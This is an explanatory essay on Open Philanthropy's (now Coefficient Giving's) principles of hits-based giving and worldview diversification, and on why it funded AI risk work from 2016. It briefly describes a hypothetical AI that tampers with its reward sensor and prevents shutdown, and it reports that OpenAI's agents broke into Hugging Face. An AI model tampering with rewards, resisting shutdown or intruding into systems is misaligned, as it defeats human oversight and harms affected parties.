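# Hits-based giving and worldview diversification: the reasoning behind Open Philanthropy's bet on AI risk

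## Open Philanthropy, its money and the basic terms

Coefficient Giving is an American philanthropic funder and adviser that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* reports more than $7 billion in grants since 2014. The grants have paid for bed nets, vaccines, campaigns on behalf of farm animals, advocacy to get more housing built in California and, since 2015, work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The organisation is one of the leading funders of that work.

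Open Philanthropy spreads its money more widely than most foundations do, and it explains why with two principles. Under hits-based giving, a funder accepts that most of its ambitious grants may fail so long as a few succeed enormously. Under worldview diversification, it puts substantial money behind each of several outlooks that differ on what matters most, rather than only the one it finds most convincing.

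### Who pays, who recommends and who decides

Tuna and Moskovitz give mainly through Good Ventures, the foundation they started in 2011. It has no staff of its own, as Tuna explained in an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Instead, Coefficient Giving's employees study causes, find and investigate possible grantees, and recommend grants. Nearly all of the foundation's giving follows their recommendations. In 2023, by its own account, Good Ventures funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and only about $4 million in other areas.

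Several legal entities award the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, most commonly the Good Ventures Foundation, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Tuna and Moskovitz hold two of the three seats on that foundation's board. They also help govern the body that advises them, as members of Coefficient Giving's board of managers. Tuna chairs that board, whose other members are the chief executive, Alexander Berger, and Elie Hassenfeld, who runs the charity evaluator GiveWell. The division of power goes back to the beginning. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012) that the two organisations worked as a single team while each kept full authority over its own resources and none over the other's.

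For years the donors mostly went along with the staff. The clearest exception came while the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy, when *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the foundation would leave a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, listed wild animals, invertebrates and the moral status of digital minds among the areas being dropped. Moskovitz replied at length. He wrote that he had deferred for a long time "until it became too much", and that each area he did not really believe in took energy, which he considered finite. He thought he could be persuaded on insect welfare, but he had considered it for a long time and had not been.

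The donors also influence the pace of spending. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Otis Reid (2026) writes that Coefficient Giving made its newest commitment to global health, announced on 30 November 2026, primarily because Moskovitz and Tuna want to spend faster, though Reid also gives reasons for doing so. The staff's principles therefore explain their recommendations better than they explain all of the foundation's spending.

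Other donors have also begun to matter, supplying over $200 million in 2025 by Tuna's figure. Their growing role was the main reason for the new name. Many outsiders had assumed that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing, and Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) acknowledges that this was a fair assumption given how the organisation started. Its programmes are now funds that any large donor can join. The method of choosing causes and dividing money among them has not changed.

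### Beyond GiveWell's evidence

GiveWell looks for charities that, on good evidence, save or improve the most lives per dollar. Tuna and Moskovitz went to it for advice in 2011, and together they set up GiveWell Labs to ask what someone with billions of dollars should fund, in any field. The project became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in June 2017. The two remain close, and Coefficient Giving still pays for many of the grants that GiveWell recommends.

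GiveWell's method works best where trials have already measured what an intervention does. For example, one of its recommended grants sends the antibiotic azithromycin to infants in Burkina Faso. A large randomised trial had already found that mass treatment cut child mortality by roughly 14%, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). An analyst can combine that figure with the local death rate and the cost of delivering the doses to estimate the cost of saving a life. Nobody can run the same kind of trial on a change to zoning law, a vaccine that does not exist yet or a research group that hopes to make AI safer. Such a grant often has only one chance to work, and its benefits may take decades to arrive. If it was meant to prevent a disaster and succeeds, there is no event to measure.

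GiveWell and Coefficient Giving assessed samples of each other's grants in 2022 and again in 2025. They nearly agreed on GiveWell's grants, where Coefficient Giving's estimates in 2025 averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's. On Coefficient Giving's grants, many of them for policy and research, the 2025 estimates differed by a factor of roughly three, up from 1.27 in 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) cautions that the cause is hard to isolate because different researchers looked at different grants in the two rounds. But analysts assessing a policy grant have to guess how often such campaigns succeed and how long a victory lasts, and GiveWell's researchers tend to be more sceptical about those guesses.

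The staff at least try to express the benefits of those grants in a common unit, but for some goals they rely less on such calculations. Coefficient Giving (2025) gives the example of reducing the chance of a bioterrorism catastrophe, where a formal estimate for a single grant is not very informative and staff instead rank grants by judgement and by progress towards intermediate goals. Reducing the risk from AI is a goal of the same kind.

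### Expected value, the next dollar and the choice of a cause

Behind both the arithmetic and the judgement lies the idea of expected value: take each possible outcome of a grant, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. For outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the sum is

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger puts the cost of saving a life through well-studied health programmes at around $5,000, so $1 million saves about 200 people. A hypothetical $1 million research grant with a 2% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 98% chance of achieving nothing has the same expected value, since 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. If the true chance is 1%, the grant's expected value falls to 100 lives, and the true chance can't be looked up. Coefficient Giving warns readers not to take its expected value estimates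 literally, even in global health.

Giving also has diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar in a cause tends to do less good than the one before, because a sensible funder takes the best opportunities first. Suppose the first $1 million for a malaria programme saves 300 lives in the worst-hit districts, the second saves 200 and the third 100. The programme has saved an average of 200 lives per million, but a donor who arrives now should expect the next million to save fewer than 100. Economists call the next dollar given the marginal dollar. A donor choosing between causes should compare what the marginal dollar would do in each, since even an impressive past record is a poor guide to this.

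Coefficient Giving applies this idea by setting a funding bar, the minimum amount of good per dollar that it must expect from a grant. In July 2026 it lowered the bar for its global health and wellbeing portfolio, which it judges mainly by measurable gains in present welfare, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At the new level, each dollar must do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, this means adding a year of healthy life for no more than $100. Coefficient Giving lowered the bar because it expected more money, which would allow it to fund less cost-effective grants after the best ones.

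The same reasoning applies to how Coefficient Giving splits funds between its own grants and GiveWell's. If GiveWell's next grant would do more good than Coefficient Giving's, staff should move money to GiveWell until the next grant from each would do about as much good. This comparison needs a common unit, and the conversion includes what Coefficient Giving calls a "fudge factor", even though both organisations work on global health and began as one team. Coefficient Giving's staff raised this factor from 1.18 to 1.6 in 2025 after the exercise with GiveWell.

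No one can estimate how much good an extra dollar would do in every field, so Open Philanthropy first chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, which it uses as rough proxies for cost-effectiveness.

- Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Factory farms hold more animals in miserable conditions than there are people alive.
- Neglectedness is how little money and attention a problem gets from others. Strep A kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but receives around 100 times less funding for vaccine research and development.
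- Tractability is how far a funder's money could bring progress. After a study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food authority acted on it, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

Neglectedness matters because giving has diminishing returns, so the best opportunities are probably still open where few others give. But it can mislead. Tuna points out that a problem may lack funders because it is hard to make progress on, and she relies on tractability to tell a speculative bet from a leap of faith. Berger reports that the organisation has come to give tractability less weight than the other two criteria, after seeing progress in causes it had expected to be stuck. These positions are compatible, but Berger's is more favourable to funding work on a problem like AI risk, where it is easier to argue that the stakes are high than to show that a given grant will help.

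### AI risk grants and the two questions

An AI risk grant pays mostly for people's work. Some grants fund tests of what the most capable systems can do, such as whether they could help someone break into computer networks or carry out dangerous biological research. Others fund safeguards, such as research on detecting AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend, or think tanks that work on policy. A good deal of the money goes to training. Open Philanthropy supported the programme that became MATS, which runs research fellowships of 10 to 12 weeks, and Berger writes that over 80% of its fellows have gone on to work in AI safety and security. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that another recipient, the nonprofit Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing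 AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. All these grants are meant to prevent a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity or permanently damages its prospects, whether because people misuse AI or because they lose control of it. Coefficient Giving does not expect companies to spend enough on prevention unprompted, because they benefit quickly from more capable systems, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne largely by others.

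A funder who accepts all of this still has to decide which AI grants to make. Nearly every candidate is uncertain, few will produce a result like the azithromycin trial, and requiring strong evidence would rule out most of them. Hits-based giving is Open Philanthropy's approach to choosing grants within a single cause.

The rule of matching margins does not settle how much money AI risk should get compared with malaria or farm animals, because it would need an exchange rate between a year of healthy human life, a year of an animal's suffering and a slightly smaller chance of human extinction. Berger argues that most possible rates would send the whole budget to one kind of work. Coefficient Giving therefore tries to use shared units within each portfolio, so that a grant to reduce lead exposure competes with a grant for vaccines. AI and biosecurity are in a different portfolio, for global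 catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving divides the budget between portfolios based more on how much weight it gives to the worldview behind each one.

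## Hits-based giving: accepting many failures for a few large successes

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), an essay on Open Philanthropy's blog, contains the fullest statement of this principle. Karnofsky compares two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, he counts them as equally promising, and he is open to funding work that is more than 90% likely to fail.

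The example gives a funder no reason to go looking for long shots, because the two grants come out equal. For that, Karnofsky needs a longer argument:

1. A funder should do as much expected good as it can, and should neither seek nor avoid risk for its own sake.
2. Grants differ enormously in what they achieve, so a few successes account for a large share of all the good done.
3. Those successes tend to look unpromising beforehand, because ideas that look promising to everyone have already found funders.
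4. A funder should therefore drop any rule that would have screened them out.

The less likely a grant is to succeed, the more good it must do when it succeeds. Suppose a safe grant does one unit of good per dollar, while a long shot does H units per dollar with probability p and none otherwise. The long shot is better only if p × H is greater than 1. If one long shot in ten succeeds, a success must do more than ten times as much good per dollar as the safe grant.

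A safe grant can be hard to beat. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2018 comparison by the research group Rethink Priorities between vaccine research and the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed net charity that GiveWell recommended. Research on the smallpox, malaria and rotavirus vaccines did better than the nets, but only by a factor of about two if 60% of people got vaccinated, and by up to 30 if smallpox research is credited with full eradication. Four of the seven research programmes did considerably worse than nets. A grant that would do twice as much good as nets if it succeeded has to succeed half the time to match them.

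Karnofsky therefore needs evidence that much larger hits exist and that philanthropists can find them. He draws it from the history of philanthropy, the freedom philanthropists have, and venture capital.

### The historical hits

Karnofsky gives three examples of philanthropy, chosen for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farm yields in poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops that many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, paid for crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill, and Jonathan Eig credits her in *The Birth of the Pill* as the sole funder of that research. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on changing the legal profession although they couldn't predict whether they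 would succeed, and the political scientist Steve Teles argues that they changed it profoundly.

All three are successes, so a funder can't learn from them how often such bets succeed. Suppose one success is worth 1,000 ordinary grants. If it took 500 equally expensive attempts to get it, the portfolio did twice as much good as ordinary grants would have, but if it took 5,000, the portfolio did a fifth as much. Karnofsky has no count of the attempts. When he surveyed the history of philanthropy for GiveWell's *Philanthropy’s success stories*, he found little that listed where foundations had made a difference or failed to. The main exception was a casebook of 100 of the "highest-achieving" foundation initiatives since 1900.

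In a footnote to the 2016 essay, he concedes that there may be survivorship bias, the error of judging a gamble only by those who succeeded at it. But he argues that the pool of possible examples was not huge, since each of these donors would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. This limits the number of donors per issue, but the extent of the bias depends on how many issues there were and how many other projects each donor funded, which he leaves open.

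Closer study can also make a philanthropic success seem smaller. Open Philanthropy commissioned the historian Benjamin Soskis to study Health Care for the Homeless, a programme that people had repeatedly recommended to its staff as one of philanthropy's clearest successes. Soskis still attributed significant impact to philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy acknowledged that his account was more complex and that a shorter one, in a list of 100 successes, had made the impact seem relatively larger. In HistPhil's *Philanthropy and Historical Research* (2015), a historian working on the project asked what such claims are based on and whether the historical record limits them.

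Later research did not fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* describes the aim as learning from successful examples, and Coefficient Giving recalls asking historians to analyse major success stories, such as the campaign for marriage equality. Such studies can show how a donor made a difference, but not how many donors tried something similar and failed.

The Green Revolution shows how hard it is to measure even a famous hit. In 1967, India began distributing wheat varieties bred by Norman Borlaug, a Rockefeller Foundation plant breeder. When a feared famine did not come, observers credited the new farming methods, as The Conversation recounts. But we can't tell from that sequence of events what would have happened without the seeds. The economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender later used differences in when countries adopted new varieties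 to isolate their effect. Fourie reports their estimate in *Why Should We Thank Neil Armstrong for Our Daily Bread?* that the new crops raised yields by an average of 44% across 90 countries between 1965 and 2010. The economists also modelled a Green Revolution that came ten years late. This comparison is useful to a funder because early money may bring forward a discovery that someone else would have made eventually.

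An average gain of 44% is enormous, even if nobody can reliably convert it into a number of lives saved. The history therefore supports Karnofsky's more modest statement that risky gifts have had an enormous effect in "at least a few cases", but it provides little evidence about the next donor's chance of success.

### What philanthropists are free to do

Governments and companies have more money than philanthropists, but governments have to justify their spending to a wide public and companies have to make a profit. A philanthropist can wait decades for a result, or back an idea whose importance only a specialist would see. Karnofsky concludes that philanthropists are best suited to funding projects that are unlikely to succeed but could have large benefits.

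Science funding offers a partial test. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared biologists funded in two different ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, funds researchers for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and gives researchers it drops two more years of funding. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, have more specific aims and end immediately if the agency does not renew them.

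The economists followed 73 Hughes scientists until 2006, and MIT News reported the results of their working paper. Compared with government-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, the Hughes group wrote twice as many papers in the top 5% by citations and three times as many in the top 1%. The economists also compared the Hughes group with 92 scientists on a government grant for highly promising projects. The Hughes group wrote no more papers in the top 5% than these scientists did, but 50% more in the top 1%.

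In both comparisons, the advantage was greatest among the most cited papers, as Karnofsky's argument would predict. But the scientists were not randomly assigned to their funders. The Hughes institute selects a small elite, and the result depends heavily on which other scientists they are compared with. A sceptical post on the blog Nintil says the effect may be too good to be true and questions whether the model would work on a larger scale.

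Governments can also make this kind of bet. Development Innovation Ventures, a fund at USAID, then the main US foreign aid agency, paid for pilots of new ideas and gave larger grants to those that worked. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who co-founded the fund, studied its early results with three colleagues. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, the fund backed 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012, and nine of them reached more than a million people. The researchers had good enough data to value the benefits of five of those nine, including road safety stickers, water treatment dispensers and affordable glasses.

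Those five alone produced at least $17 in social benefit for every dollar spent on all 41. This estimate is cautious in counting the other 36 as worth nothing, but Kremer was assessing a fund he had helped to create. The estimate is better evidence for hits-based giving than the historical stories because the researchers started with every grant the fund had made in those years and included the cost of the failures.

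It also complicates the claim about philanthropists' special role, since a government agency took the risks. But the fund was tiny by government standards. The $30 million Congress set aside for it in the 2021 budget was about 0.1% of USAID's total, and the fund had stopped taking applications in 2017 because its funding was uncertain.

### The likeness to venture capital

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, most of which disappoint. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) examined American startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of the gross return. The pattern has persisted, according to data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures that Levine (2019) reports in *The Markets Are Great . .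 . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*. Almost two thirds of financings over the previous decade lost money, and fewer than 4% returned ten times the investment or more.

Even the best venture funds lose money on many of their investments. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* draws on data from Horsley Bridge, a company that invests in venture funds. Funds that returned more than five times their money had a higher share of losing investments than funds that returned two to three times. Their higher returns came from their largest successes, which were more frequent and returned roughly 70 times the investment, compared with about 20 times at average funds.

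We can reasonably expect from these figures that ambitious giving will have very uneven results, but not that the average result will be good. A lottery's winnings are more concentrated than any venture fund's, yet someone who bought every ticket would lose money. Ordinary successes also matter a good deal, even in venture capital, since about half of the gross return in Kerr and colleagues' data came from outside the top 6%.

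Investors can also find out whether they were right. Kerr and colleagues could measure each startup's return because investments end in an exit, such as a sale, a stock market listing or a bankruptcy, which puts a price on the company. The venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and its stake was worth over $4 billion by the time it sold in 2005. A foundation can't sell its share of a reformed law or a prevented epidemic, so it has to estimate what the change was worth and how much of it would have happened anyway. A philanthropic hit also doesn't bring in money for the next round of grants.

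Prices also help investors decide when to stop funding a project. Kerr and colleagues describe venture capital as a series of tests. In their example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is 0.01 × $10,000 − $110 = −$10, so nobody should fund it outright. Now suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project's expected value would then be 0.1 × $10,000 − $110 = $890. Since the chance of a good result is 10%, the experiment is worth running if it costs less than 0.1 × $890 = $89.

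The investor in this example turns a losing bet into a good one by paying for information first and keeping the option to stop. Donors can do the same when early results are informative, as USAID's fund did with its pilots. But a grant that takes decades to work may not show whether it is succeeding before the donor has to decide on further funding. The donor is then closer to the position of an investor who pays the full $110 at the start.

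A shareholder can lose only the money invested, but a commenter on the Forum post points out that some grants do harm, for instance by drawing attention to dangerous information. In Karnofsky's example, a failed grant has no effect. If each failure instead caused 100 deaths, the expected value of the risky grant would fall from 500 lives saved to 0.1 × 5,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 410.

Donors have one advantage over investors. They can back something that benefits millions of people and earns nothing, whereas an investor needs a company to capture some of the value it creates. Kremer and his colleagues argue that social funds can therefore find large opportunities that private investors overlook. This is a good reason to think that unfunded hits exist, though it does not help a donor identify them.

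### The rules Karnofsky drops

Karnofsky tests the usual rules of careful giving by asking whether they would discourage the largest possible hits, such as another Green Revolution. He rejects several of these rules for hits-based giving but accepts that they are sound elsewhere.

- **Strong evidence.** Good evidence takes sustained effort and money, so an idea that has it has usually attracted other funders already. Research and policy work are also hard to test in advance.
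- **High odds of success.** A funder can rarely justify high odds without strong evidence. In an earlier post, now on the blog of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell Labs had listed both "upside" and "high likelihood of success" among its chief criteria and discussed the trade-off between them. In 2016 Karnofsky gave up the second where the first was large enough.
- **Deference to experts.** Changing expert opinion on an important topic could itself be a hit. Karnofsky would worry if no experienced person agreed with the funder, but where experts disagree he is willing to take a side.
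- **Avoiding controversy.** Many hits change social norms or the minds of powerful people, and somebody usually objects. The pill was so controversial that, in his view, government and other funders neglected the research.

He also relaxes the usual caution about conflicts of interest and the expectation that a funder can fully justify each grant in public.

His test counts the hits a rule would lose but leaves out the failures it would prevent. Imagine 100 possible grants, of which 10 would be hits. A rule that rejects half of the hits and nine tenths of the failures leaves 5 hits and 9 failures. A funder with money for 14 grants would get 5 hits by following the rule, compared with an average of 1.4 by choosing at random from the original 100.

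A demand for evidence may be a rule of this kind in some fields. Among the innovations that USAID's fund supported, those based on established evidence were more likely to reach large numbers of people. The abstract of a 2021 NYU Abu Dhabi talk on the same research, *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?*, includes randomised trials run with development economists among the predictors of wide reach. The fund paid for small pilots without requiring proof, but it reserved larger grants for ideas that had already passed a test. Karnofsky's case for dropping the demand for evidence is much stronger where no such test is possible.

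### The rules he adopts

A funder who drops these rules needs another way to tell a good long shot from a bad one. Karnofsky acknowledges that hits are rare and probably hard to predict. He starts with importance, neglectedness and tractability, then considers the best and worst plausible cases. The best case, in which a project fully achieves its long-term goals, serves as a rough measure of importance. The worst case shows how much harm the project could do, and so how carefully staff should look for counterarguments. He thinks goals that seem nearly impossible often turn out to be more achievable than they looked, so he would rather aim for very large ones.

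Much then depends on knowing the field. If an exciting project has no funders, other funders may have missed it or turned it down for good reasons. Someone who knows the field only slightly can't tell which. Karnofsky therefore wants specialists who know the research, the people and the other funders, and he wants as few people as possible to make each decision. He argues that a compromise among many people is likely to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. In 2016 he and Tuna still had to approve each grant, but the long-term aim was to let the best-informed person largely set the strategy for a cause.

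Venture firms follow a similar practice. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues document in *Catching outliers* that at major firms one partner's enthusiasm is enough to approve an early-stage investment, whereas later investments need something closer to a majority. The firms say they do this to catch outliers, companies that may be superb in one respect and flawed in another.

Relying on a single champion has drawbacks. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied more than 7,000 applicants to a startup programme run by an American venture firm. Consensus decisions picked better companies on average, while the single-champion approach gave much more variable results and may have been better at finding the rare outstanding company. But judges who scored applicants alone favoured founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or school. At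 the first stage, they scored these founders' companies 8–11% higher than other judges did. When judges interviewed and discussed applicants together, the bias shrank and the choices improved. A funder could use both findings by having staff discuss a grant as a group before one person decides.

Karnofsky also prefers to support strong leaders with few or no conditions, rather than pay unremarkable people to carry out a plan the funder likes. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, give some reason for caution. They examined more than 8,000 companies that a Chicago venture firm considered, 366 of which the firm scored in detail. The companies it invested in did better than those it scored and rejected, and those did better than the ones it never scored, so the firm could select to some degree. But its scores for a company's team predicted only whether the company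 would raise $1 million, not whether it would raise more than $10 million, as most big winners do. The scores for market and product predicted that better.

A strong team may be enough to start a project but not to make it a hit. Money raised is an imperfect measure, and this was a single firm. Still, Kerr and colleagues found something similar at a large and successful venture firm, where the correlation between partners' scores and eventual returns on the companies they funded was only 0.1. Investors seem better at excluding weak candidates than at predicting which of their chosen companies will be the great success. The Hughes institute's results are more encouraging for Karnofsky's rule, but its scientists already had distinguished records, which most startup founders do not.

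Karnofsky acknowledges that funders who follow his rules will often look overconfident and underinformed, and will sometimes be so. He asks them to state their doubts, study the case against their own ideas, and keep to ordinary ethics, without lying to or coercing anyone for a cause.

### The rewrite of late 2025

After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it replaced the essay with a shorter page, *Hits-Based Giving*. The page keeps the example of 500 and 5,000 deaths and most of the argument, but gives more weight to safer grants. In 2016 Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy was likely to fail. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good.

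Berger writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he had expected the best grants to be either well-studied health programmes or long shots. Grants in between seemed to combine some risk and weak feedback with too little upside. He now thinks that high-impact grants exist at every level of risk, partly because housing policy work and global health research have done well enough to compete with direct health charities.

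The rewritten page also adds a reason for caution that the 2016 essay lacked. Staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and failed bets have real costs. Coefficient Giving therefore accepts that uncertainty can be a practical reason to prefer a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one has a high estimated expected value. A long shot is worth less if staff have overestimated its chance of success, a mistake they can't make with the certain grant in Karnofsky's example. Correcting for this optimism is still expected-value reasoning, but it means that two grants with the same initial estimate may not be equally promising.

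The historical argument has become bolder, however. Coefficient Giving presents it under the heading "History demonstrates its effectiveness" and leaves out Karnofsky's footnote on survivorship bias. It also replaces the conservative legal movement as an example with the polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk developed with money from the nonprofit March of Dimes despite scientific scepticism. Few people would dispute that the vaccine did good, but it is another success chosen after the fact. So are the recent hits Coefficient Giving lists from its own work, though it also mentions some disappointments.

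Coefficient Giving's working rules are stricter than they were in 2016. It still does not require strong evidence or consensus, but it looks for people with good track records and asks staff to forecast a grant's chances and check the forecasts later. It also won't fund a project if staff are unsure what success would look like, and it tries to support only grantees with clear goals and outputs that can be readily assessed. A research group can meet that standard by publishing papers or training people, even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster and nobody will ever be able to tell whether it did.

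## Why AI risk looked like a possible hit

In 2016, the same year as his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky used the same reasoning to argue for working on AI risk. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that Open Philanthropy would place a larger bet on AI that year than on its other focus areas, mainly in senior staff time. He did not claim to know how the future would go, but he called the decision a risk worth taking. That December, when he explained worldview diversification, he gave AI risk as an example of a cause that deserved substantial money even though Open Philanthropy thought the work would more likely than not have no impact.

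Karnofsky thought AI risk was far more important than most causes and highly neglected. His biggest doubt was whether anyone could do useful work on it yet.

### The stakes and the odds

Much of the case depends on transformative AI, Karnofsky's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that AI would probably qualify if it could do the work of most full-time jobs that existed in 2016, without human help and at a similar cost, or if it could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that changed the world that much. He wanted a broad term because a system might be far better than people in a few important fields and still lack many human abilities.

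Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, but he saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. People could misuse it, for instance to build weapons or entrench a dictatorship. It could also cause an accident by pursuing a goal its designers had not intended. He illustrated the risk of an accident with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A capable enough system might find that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and stopping anyone from switching it off. Testing might not reveal the problem, because the system might not yet have the ability or real-world access to carry out such a plan. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, since people would take precautions, but he gave no figure.

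In an interview, Holden Karnofsky compared the situation to the eve of the Industrial Revolution (Wiblin and Harris 2018). He suggested that a philanthropist living then would probably have done more good by thinking about how to make the coming change go well than by giving to the poor.

That advice is useful only to someone who has reason to think a revolution is coming. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also yield an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

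Karnofsky had little hard evidence for these figures. In the survey he considered most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He suspected that most answers were off the cuff, so he gave more weight to long discussions with three technical advisers: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. Together with three other young researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that no one had yet reproduced in a machine. The list was not clearly long, and no problem on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined judgement pointed to a chance of at least 10%.

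The three advisers were early in their careers and were friends Karnofsky had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, the movement to do the most good possible. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample and that most of the conversations behind his estimate were undocumented. He worried about being in an echo chamber, so his team asked to speak with 35 other AI researchers and spoke with 25. They found fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few prominent researchers they suspected were sceptics declined to talk, and most of the 25 had not thought much about the risks. Open Philanthropy later described the forecast as very contentious.

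Karnofsky nevertheless thought a 10% chance was enough, because the stakes were so much higher than in any of Open Philanthropy's work on US policy that they more than made up for a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive in time to matter. He also thought a twenty-year timeline made the work urgent, since philanthropy often takes that long to build up a field of research. If he had thought the chance negligible, he would still have funded the cause, but as a lower priority.

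### Why so few people were working on it

Karnofsky had doubted this argument for years. He first heard it in 2007 from supporters of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on keeping powerful AI systems' goals in line with human values. He found it interesting, but almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he assumed that the experts had good objections they weren't bothering to explain. In 2012 he published his best guess at their objection, which was that people could build advanced AI as a tool that gives answers instead of an agent that acts on its own. He also rejected a claim he often heard from MIRI's supporters, that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity.

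In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recounts that he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and he heard few concrete reasons for dismissing it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 with a message much like MIRI's. Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it won a good deal of praise. At least one mainstream AI researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed that there was a problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools.

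Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks involved a mix of technical and social questions that did not belong to any branch of computer science. If he was right, other funders had missed the cause for a bad reason, and hits-based funders look for such causes. But it also meant that no established group of experts could tell him if he was wrong.

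Little money was being spent on AI risk. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts worldwide spending on reducing the risk from highly advanced AI at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. MIRI had the largest research group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers. The figures for companies are rough guesses, and the total leaves out mainstream computer science that might turn out to be useful. Even if the true figure for 2016 was five times as high, worldwide spending was only $33 million.

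Karnofsky worried that the cause had stopped being neglected just as he came to support it. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy helped fund that round of grants and paid for a survey of the field. By 2016 Musk had shifted his focus to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He admitted that AI companies might do all the relevant work themselves, making Open Philanthropy's grants unnecessary.

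### What money could do

Karnofsky had long thought that technical research on AI risk was probably premature, because by the time transformative AI arrived, researchers would be using such different methods that earlier work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind because this objection is much weaker if the technology arrives within 20 years, and because his advisers had shown him specific problems that researchers could start on straight away. These included designing a learning system that would not tamper with its own reward, making systems easier to understand, and making them detect when their surroundings differed from those they were trained in.

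Karnofsky planned to fund technical research of this kind, independent policy analysis, existing organisations and fellowships for new researchers. His main aim was to get more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about the risks. Those people might be useful later even if their first projects were not, and he believed philanthropists were particularly good at steadily supporting a young field. He told Wiblin and Harris that a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, had studied how donors helped academic fields to grow. Professors already have specialities and are unlikely to switch to a topic that nobody in universities discusses.

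There were few grants ready to make, so the bet consisted mostly of staff time. Karnofsky also thought it would be easy to do harm. Publicity could lead to exaggerated media coverage and then to premature regulation, which might turn AI researchers against the subject. In 2016 he thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful, because AI systems at the time posed few risks.

### Later tests of the premises

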